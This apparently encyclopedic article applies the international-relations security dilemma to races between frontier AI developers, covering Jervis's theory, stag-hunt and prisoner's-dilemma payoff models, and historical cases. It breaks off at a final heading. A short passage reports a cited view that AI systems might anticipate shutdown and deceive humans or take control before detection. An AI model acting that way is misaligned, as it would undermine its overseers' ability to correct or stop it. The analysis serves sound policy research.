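# The security dilemma and misperception of intent between rival AI developers

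## What a security dilemma is and how it applies to AI developers

A security dilemma arises when the measures one party takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. The concept comes from international relations, where it helps explain how states that would all have settled for peace end up in an arms race or a war. Writers on AI have since applied it to frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. A developer that would rather go slowly may still hurry if it expects a rival to hurry, and its haste then gives the rival the same reason to hurry.

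### Origins

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each has reason to fear attack or domination, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure, and they arm in turn. Herz called the outcome a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation", and it can arise even if no group wants conquest.

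The British historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but he attributed it to fear and the human capacity for evil. Herz had attributed it to the absence of a common authority, which scholars of international relations call anarchy. Butterfield also saw the dilemma behind every war, which Herz did not. If anarchy is the cause, two AI companies under one government should suffer from the dilemma much less than two states do, but a shared legal system may not help them much if fear is enough to cause it.

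The American political scientist Robert Jervis did most to turn the idea into a theory that can be applied to cases, in his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) and his article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The article points out that states, unlike householders who put bars on their windows, can seldom protect themselves without alarming their neighbours. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. The British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked how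 exposed German colonies and trade were to the British navy.

### The stag hunt and the price of trust

Jervis explains the logic with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who runs after a rabbit gets a smaller meal and leaves the others with nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will chase the rabbit, so a single hunter's doubt is enough to ruin the hunt. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but restrains itself only if it expects the other to.

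Two AI developers face four possible outcomes. Write CC when both hold back, DC when a developer races while its rival holds back, DD when both race, and CD when the developer holds back while its rival races. In a trust dilemma the developer ranks them in that order, best to worst. If it puts probability $p$ on the rival's restraint, holding back is the better bet when

$$p > \frac{DD - CD}{(CC - DC) + (DD - CD)}$$

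If the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, $p$ must exceed one half. If CD is worth −7 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.9, even though the developer values mutual restraint as much as before.

These values are only illustrations, since Jervis works with rankings, but they fit his claim that fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else. He cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe all but certain. Even if they had agreed completely about Soviet intentions, they could still have disagreed about the program.

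The prisoner's dilemma differs from the stag hunt in the order of the top two outcomes. Its players would rather exploit a cooperative partner (DC) than cooperate with it (CC), so in a single round a player does better by defecting whatever the partner does. This difference in preferences also separates two kinds of rival. A security seeker prefers CC to DC and races only because it fears that its rival will. An expansionist prefers DC, so it would race even if it were sure its rival would hold back.

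*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible AI race between the United States and China, models the race as a trust dilemma, assuming that both states are informed and rational. Much of the dispute about the AI race is over whether real developers have the preferences that define a trust dilemma. Planners can also miss the best outcome by failing to consider it. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It recommends building after comparing the cases where only Britain builds, only Russia builds and both build, but it omits the case where neither does.

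### Rival diagnoses, opposite remedies

An actor that fears for its security and one that wants to expand both race, and they look alike from outside. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, points out that the same hostile acts can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. If states could tell motives from behavior alone, he reasons, they would recognize a security dilemma when they were in one and try to cope with it. Historians have to look for motives in the archives, and even with the archives open they disagree about states' motives in 1914.

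So governments have to act on a guess, and two models of how wars begin imply opposite responses. The 1976 book describes both, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a handout for a course on American foreign policy, summarizes them.

In the spiral model, conflict grows from mutual fear among parties who would each prefer restraint, and the remedy is conciliation. One side applies pressure and expects better behavior, but the other becomes angry or frightened and hardens its position. The first side concludes that it pressed too gently and presses harder, and a minor difference grows into a confrontation.

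In the deterrence model, conflict happens because nobody firmly opposed an ambitious party. Its rival makes a concession and expects better behavior, but the ambitious party concludes that its threats worked and demands more. When the rival finally refuses and warns it to stop, the ambitious party thinks the warning is a bluff and goes too far. Under this model, the way to prevent conflict is to be firm from the start.

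Jervis supplies a case of each error. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the proverb about the guilty who flee when no one pursues them. This is how a state in a spiral reasons: it assumes the other side knows its arms are defensive, so it takes any objection as proof of guilt. Britain made the opposite error in the 1930s. Many in Britain believed that clumsy diplomacy had brought on the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fair settlement would satisfy. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but applied to Hitler, in Jervis's words, it "helped destroy Europe". Knowing about the security dilemma made this mistake more likely, so teaching the concept to AI developers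 may not be enough. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) finds that some wars followed from overestimates of hostility and others from underestimates.

The MIT OpenCourseWare handout suggests some checks for choosing between concessions and threats. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it will read any concession as weakness. An aggressor that sincerely believes it is innocent is a harder case, and the handout allows that appeasing it may be safer. Conceding to a strong state is riskier than conceding to a weak one, since the strong state will think its threats worked. It also matters whether the concession gives the other side more power to take more. Conceding AI capability plausibly would, if each generation of systems helps to build the next, and that would make it damaging to concede to an expansionist developer by mistake.

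Two things complicate the choice between the models. First, a spiral doesn't require a mistake. A second handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes states that know their measures threaten others and will provoke a response, but take them anyway because they see no other way to be safe. Better communication doesn't help with this kind of spiral. Second, a party may have defensive motives and still be impossible to reassure. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, shifts in power or their own high demands for security prevent such a bargain. He thinks conciliating a state that no reassurance can satisfy would be as dangerous as appeasing an aggressor.

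### Offense, defense and the four worlds

The security dilemma has been severe in some periods and mild in others, even though there has never been a world government. Jervis explains this variation with two factors.

The offense-defense balance describes whether it is easier to attack or to defend at a given cost. Jervis divides it into two questions. The first is whether a dollar of defense offsets more than a dollar of offense. If it does, each side can answer the other's buildup with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. The second is whether the forces already in place do better by striking first or by waiting, which determines what happens in a crisis.

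Distinguishability is whether an outsider can tell defensive or cautious activity from offensive or reckless activity. When outsiders can, peaceful states recognize one another, and an aggressor reveals itself by what it buys. Delegates to the interwar disarmament conferences argued at length over whether weapons could be sorted this way. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought a weapon's character depended on which end of it you were looking at. The British Foreign Secretary, John Simon, answered that practical people could see that some things lay well to one side of the line, even if the line wasn't a fine one. Fixed forts are fairly clearly defensive. Anti-aircraft missiles are less clear. They seem defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to come, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without the cover they gave its troops.

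Together the variables produce four worlds, here with a military example of each from Jervis.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offense from defense** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors. *Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood it.* | A dilemma, but a milder one. States can react slowly and still be safe. *Two nuclear powers with well-protected land-based missiles.* |
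| **Outsiders can tell offense from defense** | No dilemma, but aggression remains possible, and its preparation gives warning. *Two nuclear powers that rely on missile submarines which the other side can hunt down.* | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. *Two nuclear powers that rely on missile submarines which nobody can find.* |

Jervis's second example of the doubly stable world is Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century, had its leaders understood their weapons. Trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favored the defender, but generals who remembered Bismarck's quick victories believed the opposite and planned to attack. Europe therefore belongs in the best of the four worlds if judged by its technology and in the worst if judged by its leaders' beliefs, and the governments of 1914 acted on those beliefs. AI developers have even less experience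 with their technology. Where AI belongs among the four worlds depends largely on whether outsiders can tell careful frontier work from a sprint, in which developers try to reach decisive AI capability first and cut safety work where it slows them down. If outsiders cannot tell by looking, a cautious developer needs a costly signal, an act that a reckless developer would lose too much by copying.

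### Preemption and preventive action

Fear can also lead a party to act first, rather than only arm. The action is preemptive if the party takes it because it believes its rival is about to act, and preventive if it does so because it expects the rival to be too strong later. Bismarck, the German chancellor, compared preventive war to suicide "from fear of death", though he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

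Both preemptive and preventive motives were present in July 1914. Jervis writes that each side had a preemptive motive because it believed that whoever moved first could break up the other's mobilization, and knew that the other believed this too. The navies felt no such pressure, since mines, submarines and coastal guns protected ships in port, so they prepared to defend themselves. In a later article, Jervis attributes a preventive motive to Austria and Germany, which he says attacked largely because they thought events were moving against them. A state that is pessimistic enough about its future may attack even without good odds. Japan, for example, attacked Russia in 1904 although its army put the chance of victory at one half and its navy expected to lose half of its ships.

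Preemptive and preventive motives call for different remedies. A developer about to preempt might stop if it learned that its rival was not planning to act against it. That news would do little to stop a developer bent on preventive action, because it fears the power its rival will hold in a few years, perhaps under different leaders. Jervis notes that even sincere decision makers cannot bind their successors.

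### The rivals in AI

A rival's lead in AI seems worth fearing because it could result in superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The first developer to build it might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or might lose control of it. Loss of control means that a system pursues aims its developer did not choose and nobody can stop it any longer. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.

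This second danger has no close counterpart in the naval race, because a battleship did not threaten the country that launched it. *The Manhattan Trap* counts loss of control, war between great powers and the concentration of power as three barriers that a state would have to get past to "win" a race to superintelligence. It argues that the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous. In the stag hunt, the danger lowers DC, the value of racing alone, but only for a developer that believes in it. Other things equal, such a developer needs less confidence that its rival will hold back in order to hold back itself.

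Within the United States, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete for customers, researchers and computing power. The United States and China also compete in AI as states, each with its own companies. China's include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

On Herz's account, the security dilemma should be much weaker between two American companies than between the US and Chinese governments. The companies answer to a government that can bind them both, and courts enforce their contracts. Staff also move between companies, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and they bring a fair idea of how their previous employer works and what it worries about. States have no court above them and do not exchange staff.

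No AI company faces loss of sovereignty, which Jervis treats as the worst consequence of misplaced trust. But he also argues that states can risk some trust because they are hard to destroy, and a company is much easier to destroy. A company that falls behind for a year or two may lose its investors and its best people. National rules can restrain every American developer but not their Chinese rivals, and an American company can always point to those rivals.

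By late 2026, some writers had begun to count AI systems themselves as a possible party to the security dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, describes a dilemma in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand while AI anticipates that humans may try to shut it down. The article cites examples of deception in current systems and reports that experts disagree on whether people would be likely to detect a misaligned system before it took control. This uncertainty also affects relations between rival developers, because a developer that cannot be sure its own system is safe has little to offer a competitor who asks for proof.

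## The view that fear, more than ambition, drives the race

Several writers on the AI race think fear causes most of the haste. They see the leading rivals mainly as security seekers, each of which would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. If these writers are right, the spiral model fits the race better than the deterrence model, and threats will make the race worse. Developers would then do better to show restraint that others can check and to stop alarming their rivals.

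### The signs of fear

People who argue for racing usually give fear as their reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely. He warned that a country a few months behind on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can) might be "permanently left behind". *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, observes that advocates of racing present it as a way to stop an adversary from getting a decisive advantage first, not as a bid for hegemony.

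Companies reason in much the same way. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, a September 2026 opinion column in The Indian Express, describes a collective action problem in which companies cannot slow down because of other companies, and countries cannot because of other countries. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their effort between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, which is hard to explain by ambition alone.

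Actions that one side takes out of fear can then frighten the other. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which might lead to an "eternal 1991". He meant this as a defense of democracy, but Katzke and Futerman point out that the plan also gives China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security.

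Controls on AI models have followed a similar course, with each government taking steps that make sense as self-protection but give the other something new to worry about. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that American officials began to decide who may use the most advanced American models, partly because they suspected that Chinese entities would use them to attack critical infrastructure. China was moving toward similar controls on its own models, and its leaders similarly feared American attacks. Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, while American authorities moved toward barring companies and government agencies from using Chinese ones.

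Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung make the general case for this view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments can easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead. They see the idea of a race to superintelligence as mainly American. They don't think China is obviously running such a race, though others dispute this. But they warn that China may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

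Some of their evidence fits ambition better than fear. They report that much of the lobbying for competitive policies comes from the technology industry, and they compare the industry to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats and stood to gain from the response. In such a case, the government's fear may be sincere while the people encouraging that fear want money. The Trump administration also speaks of "global AI dominance", a larger goal than safety, but a sufficiently frightened state may think that only dominance will make it safe.

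### Why a state that wants security should not want to win

Fear explains the race only if the racers would prefer not to race, and Katzke and Futerman argue that this is so. They accept the racers' own premises, without defending them, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states mainly want to survive. Anyone who rejects these premises no longer has the main reason to race.

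They begin with the risk of war, arguing that an advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it removes that power's ability to retaliate. A rival that understood this would regard the leader's project as a threat to its own existence, and might attack the data centers before the work was finished. The leader could try to hide the project, but its energy use, supply chains and the movements of its researchers would probably give it away. Even perfect security would not solve the problem, because a rival that could no longer keep pace by spying would have more reason to attack.

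Katzke and Futerman also argue that if AI could give one state a decisive advantage, as the racers assume, loss of control becomes more likely and more damaging. If AI improved gradually, other states would keep up and nobody would get that advantage. The racers' argument therefore depends on a sudden leap, perhaps because AI systems have begun to improve themselves. A sudden leap would leave very little time to check whether the methods that controlled the last system still work on the new one. And a system that could defeat every rival army could probably defeat its owner's as well. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

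A state that avoided both dangers would still face a threat from the people who ran the system. They would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens that the state had over its rivals, and could stage a coup more easily. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that these dangers together make racing alone (DC) worth less than mutual restraint (CC), so they call the race a trust dilemma.

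Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. They think that superintelligence's effect on the balance of power is very hard to predict, but that the mere possibility of a decisive advantage could set off an arms race. They warn that the United States could lose the race, that the race could lead to war, and that humans could lose control of AI. A race would leave less time for safety work, draw people and money away from it, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

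Rendall and colleagues think each state has reason to share its safety methods with rivals, since no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. They cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. An expansionist state might also share such methods, since a rival's runaway system would threaten it too, so sharing them is only weak evidence of good intent.

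Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. That is true in a trust dilemma, but each state can choose only its own restraint and hope that the other does the same.

*The Manhattan Trap* describes a case in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. A state that cares only about its survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. It will stop only if it is more than 90% sure that China will not build one. This calculation doesn't depend on ambition, and China can make the same one.

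### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Many people accept that a race is dangerous and still think it inevitable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, traces this belief to the idea that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of that game, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a player's beliefs about its rival make no difference. A government would race whether it badly misjudged its rival or understood it perfectly. Correcting misperceptions would not help, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, could.

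In a trust dilemma, by contrast, the outcome depends on what the players believe. Two players who both want to avoid a race can start one because of a false belief, and good evidence can lead them to stop.

The essay uses nuclear weapons to show how the same technology can produce both games. Suppose building a bomb costs 1 and a country that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. A country then ends up with 1 if it builds alone, 0 if neither builds, −1 if both do, and −2 if only the rival does. Building is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Using the bomb is different, because a country that strikes first suffers retaliation and ends up with −2, against 0 if both refrain. If the rival will strike anyway, striking weakens the blow and the country gets −4 instead of −5. Each side therefore refrains as long as it expects the other to.

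Hunter Ash, whom the essay quotes, thinks AI lacks this protection. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear AI think building a superintelligence is equivalent to firing it. The loser would have no chance to retaliate, so Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The essay replies that even without retaliation, a lone racer may be harmed by its own system.

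The essay and a RAND report published the year before both quantify the disagreement. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI receives $A$, and the other receives $B$ from adopting the winner's technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is $x$, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose $c$, which represents disasters that would hit everyone, such as loss of control or war.

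By accelerating, a country improves its expected winnings by

$$g = (0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

If its rival is already accelerating, the country will suffer $c$ whatever it does, so it always does better by accelerating too. If its rival is holding back, the country has to weigh $g$ against $c$. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when $g$ is greater and a stag-hunt coordination game, or trust dilemma, when $c$ is greater. The report's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but its model allows for both.

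The essay gives the winner $W$ and has the loser lose the same amount. There is a chance $q$ that the winner loses control of its system, and then both sides lose $D$. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. A country that builds alone gains from a controlled system but risks doom, so the game is a trust dilemma when

$$q > \frac{W}{W + D}$$

If doom is as bad as winning is good, $q$ must exceed 50%, which is close to Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, $q$ only has to exceed 10%.

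The table below shows each model at a low and a high level of risk, using illustrative numbers. The RAND model uses $A = 10$, $B = 2$ and $x = 0.25$, so $g = 2$. The essay's model uses $W = 10$ and $D = 90$. The last row applies the stag hunt formula to find how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

| | RAND model, $c = 1$ | RAND model, $c = 3$ | Essay's model, $q = 5\%$ | Essay's model, $q = 20\%$ |
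|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back (CC)** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Races alone (DC)** | 7 | 5 | 5 | −10 |
| **Both race (DD)** | 5 | 3 | −4.5 | −18 |
| **Holds back alone (CD)** | 3 | 1 | −14 | −26 |
| **Game** | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
| **Confidence needed** | No amount is enough | 67% | No amount is enough | 44% |

The two models have nearly the same form. In both, a country should hold back when its confidence that the rival will also hold back exceeds the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost. This ratio is $g/c$ in the RAND model and $(1-q)W/qD$ in the essay's model. If the ratio is above 1, no level of confidence is high enough to justify holding back, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

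Their assumptions differ in ways that affect the ratio. Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the countries will certainly build AGI, so restraint means that AGI arrives more slowly and safely. In the essay, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, and a country that holds back alone is certain to lose. The RAND model also keeps the prize separate from the danger, while in the essay a disaster destroys the prize. A rise in risk therefore counts twice in the essay, because it makes racing more dangerous and the prize less likely.

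The essay also argues that the harm of losing, however great, cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that races alone doesn't lose the race. Supporters of racing often miss this. The claim is correct, but as in the stag hunt, a worse defeat still raises the confidence each side needs in the other's restraint. In the last column of the table, if the loss from defeat is 50 instead of 10, a country must be 71% sure of its rival's restraint instead of 44%. The fear view describes this kind of case, in which both countries want restraint but neither dares to rely on the other's.

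Even in a prisoner's dilemma, beliefs matter somewhat if the players meet repeatedly. In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose their pace each round until one reaches AGI, and earn ordinary returns from their AI in the meantime. They can keep to the slower pace by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does. This works only if the slower pace earns more than mutual acceleration, AGI is unlikely in any one round, and each country can detect when the other has accelerated. Cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish a cheat.

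### A spiral in numbers

The RAND model assumes that both countries know the payoffs and see them the same way. Real developers don't know how reluctant their rivals are to race, and that uncertainty can turn a little ambition into a lot of racing.

Take a large pool of developers, and let each meet a rival drawn at random. Every developer has a private cost of racing, which may reflect its worries about safety, its expenses or its conscience. These costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A developer gains 1 if it races alone, and loses 9 if it holds back while its rival races. Let $r$ be the chance that the rival races. The developer races if its cost is below

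$$(1 - r) \times 1 + r \times 9$$

Suppose first that nobody expects a rival to race. Only the expansionists, the 10% of developers with costs below 1, will race. Once everyone realizes that a rival has a 10% chance of racing, the cutoff rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, so 18% race. When developers expect 18% to race, the cutoff rises to 2.44 and the share to 24.4%. The share then rises to 29.5%, then 33.6%, and eventually settles at 50%, where the share expected to race equals the share that does.

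In 81% of pairs in this example, both developers would hold back if each were sure the other would too. Yet at least one developer races in 75% of pairs. This happens even though all the developers reason correctly about one another, and they can work through every step of that reasoning without seeing anyone race.

Four out of five racers are security seekers, which illustrates the view that fear, more than ambition, drives the race. A developer that assumed every racing rival was an expansionist would therefore be wrong 80% of the time, and if it responded with threats, it would mostly frighten developers that were already afraid.

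The outcome depends heavily on how much a developer loses by falling behind. With the same number of expansionists, the share of developers that race settles at 20% if the loss is 6 instead of 9, at 33% if it is 8, and at 100% if it is 10. A policy that made falling behind less harmful could therefore do a lot of good without changing anyone's intentions. In the RAND model, for example, a leader that reliably shared the benefits of AGI would raise $B$ and so reduce the reward for racing.

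In this example, fear accounts for most of the racing, but it has this effect only if some developers are ambitious. If a developer gained nothing by racing alone, there would be no expansionists, nobody would have a reason to go first, and with a loss of 9 the share of racers would be zero.

Developers can fear an ambition that none of them has. Suppose no developer would gain anything by racing alone, but each wrongly believes that its rivals are like the original pool. Each then expects its rival to race with 50% probability, so it races if its own cost is below 4.5. As a result, 45% of developers race, though none is an expansionist. Their mistaken belief about rivals' motives does nearly as much damage as real expansionists did before.

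The exact percentages depend on costs being evenly spread. If most developers had costs above 5, the spiral would stop earlier, and if many had costs just above 1, it would grow faster at the start.

### The payoffs are assumptions

Critics can fairly object that nobody has measured these payoffs. Writers choose the numbers themselves, and whether those numbers produce a trust dilemma depends on whether the writer thinks the danger or the prize is large. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

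In *The Manhattan Trap*, how sure a state must be of its rival before holding back depends heavily on the payoffs chosen. The paper's sample payoffs give each state 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. The text requires a state that races alone to get 2 and a state that holds back alone to get 0, but the printed table swaps these two values. With the values the text requires, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will too. In the paper's example of the state that fears Chinese superintelligence, the threshold was 90%. Weak verification would be enough in the first case, but the second would require something close to proof.

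The required confidence depends on how much a state loses by racing against a peaceful rival compared with how much it loses by trusting an aggressive one. Katzke and Futerman expect it to be low because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race, but the size of that gap doesn't determine it. Suppose the payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 9 for racing alone, −10 for a mutual race and −30 for holding back alone. The gap between restraint and a mutual race is now 20 instead of 9, yet a state needs to be 95% sure that its rival will hold back. The three dangers in *The Manhattan Trap* do lower the required confidence, because they make racing alone worse. If they raised the chance of disaster in the 90% example from 10% to 50%, the required confidence would fall to 50%.

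The essay tries to base its numbers on what developers say. It reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more, and argues that cooperation should therefore be possible by the lab leaders' own estimates. But 10% is the break-even point only if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the chance is "not zero", which could mean well under 10%. One reader objected that a winner might gain the resources of the whole reachable universe, which could make the prize larger than the loss. The same reader noted that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from old age has a strong personal reason to hurry.

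An observer also can't infer the payoffs from how developers behave, since distrust would make them race in a trust dilemma too. They might even race by mistake. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) grants that AI developers say they are racing and act accordingly, but denies that going fast is clearly good for them, even selfishly.

The models do show that selfishness alone doesn't make a race inevitable. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarizes a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, claims only that a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest under some conditions. It treats whether those conditions exist today as a separate question. The objection about unmeasured payoffs also applies to people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma, since they assume that the prize outweighs the danger.

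Payoffs also depend partly on what governments believe about the technology. In the RAND model, cooperation becomes possible when both countries believe that the risk exceeds the advantage of being first. If only one believes this, the other still has the same reason to race as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the cautious country would be foolish to trust it. The Indian Express reports that in September 2026 Altman and Amodei called for international cooperation on AI, and President Trump rejected it in his address to the UN General Assembly. The leaders of two leading AI companies thus seem to rate the dangers of the race higher than the government that would have to negotiate with China does.

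## The view that a rival's good intent cannot be relied on

In a trust dilemma, a developer should hold back once it is confident enough that its rival will too. Some writers doubt that a developer could ever have good grounds for that confidence. They think that outsiders cannot see a rival's intentions, that a new leader or board may change them, and that wrongly trusting a rival does more harm than wrongly suspecting one. They conclude that a careful developer should stay ahead of its rivals and use part of its lead to make its systems safe.

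### Offensive realism

The political scientist John Mearsheimer sets out the theory behind this position, which he calls offensive realism, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He assumes that states have no authority above them, that great powers can hurt one another, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, that states want above all to survive, and that they act rationally. None of these assumptions makes a state aggressive, but he concludes that great powers will look for chances to gain power at one another's expense, because the strongest state is the safest.

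Analysts can count a rival's tanks, but its intentions exist only in the minds of a few leaders, who may lie about them. Even a correct judgment of those intentions goes out of date, because leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis also notes.

Jervis also starts from anarchy and fear, but he thinks security seekers can sometimes recognize one another and relax. Under offensive realism, a security seeker will still try to dominate its rivals if it gets a good chance, so knowing that a rival seeks security offers little comfort. Critics can point to neighbors that did relax, such as France and Germany. Mearsheimer answers that American troops have kept the peace in Europe, much as a higher authority would.

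Mearsheimer, like Katzke and Futerman, sees a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons as an obstacle to world dominance. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence would remove this obstacle. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. If he is right, offensive realism implies that no great power can safely leave superintelligence to another.

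Intentions can change quickly in companies too. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within a week he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. In China, the state may overrule a company's managers. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview with Anthropic's head of national security policy, Chhabra says that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from view. He thinks it is safe to assume that China's army and intelligence services will use any civilian technology that helps them.

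### The price of each mistake

A government that cannot read its rival still has to choose, and it can compare the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let $e$ be the probability that the rival is an expansionist rather than a security seeker that will hold back if trusted. With the four outcomes labeled as in the stag hunt, racing is the better bet when

$$e > \frac{CC - DD}{CC - CD}$$

Whether to race depends on two possible losses. Distrusting a security seeker turns mutual restraint into a mutual race, while trusting an expansionist means holding back alone instead of racing too. Racing is justified once the probability that the rival is expansionist reaches the first loss divided by the sum of both. If mutual restraint is worth 10, a mutual race 8 and holding back alone −10, the losses are 2 and 18, so a 10% suspicion is enough. People who reason this way can believe that their rival is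 probably peaceful and still refuse to trust it.

The result depends on how bad a mutual race is. If the risk of losing control of AI lowers the value of a mutual race from 8 to 0, the government should race only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to be an expansionist. Aschenbrenner considers a close race extremely dangerous, and this belief weakens the case for merely matching a rival's speed. He wants the United States to have a lead long enough to let it slow down.

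### The Soviet biological weapons program

Trusting a rival's good intent has failed badly before. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling these weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly continued its program while appearing to match American restraint.

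In fact, the Soviet government expanded its biological weapons program, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). A new organization, Biopreparat, ran institutes and factories that officially worked on medicines and vaccines but secretly worked on weapons based on plague, anthrax and smallpox. Much of the equipment would have suited either purpose, so even a visitor might not have known what a plant was for.

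Outsiders got a glimpse of the Soviet biological weapons program in 1979, when anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and some other scientists considered the Soviet explanation plausible for years. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the program. Meselson later led a team to Sverdlovsk, and its paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

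Seventeen years passed between the signing of the treaty and Pasechnik's defection. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a government deceived for even a fraction of that time might find out too late. But the Soviet deception did the United States little harm, because its nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack.

Fear may also have helped drive the Soviet program. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had ended the American program. So Soviet scientists may have been security seekers who misread an honest act of restraint. This hardly matters to people who want to keep a lead, since the treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union whatever its motive. The case is weaker evidence against agreements with inspections, because the treaty had none.

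### A lead as time for safety

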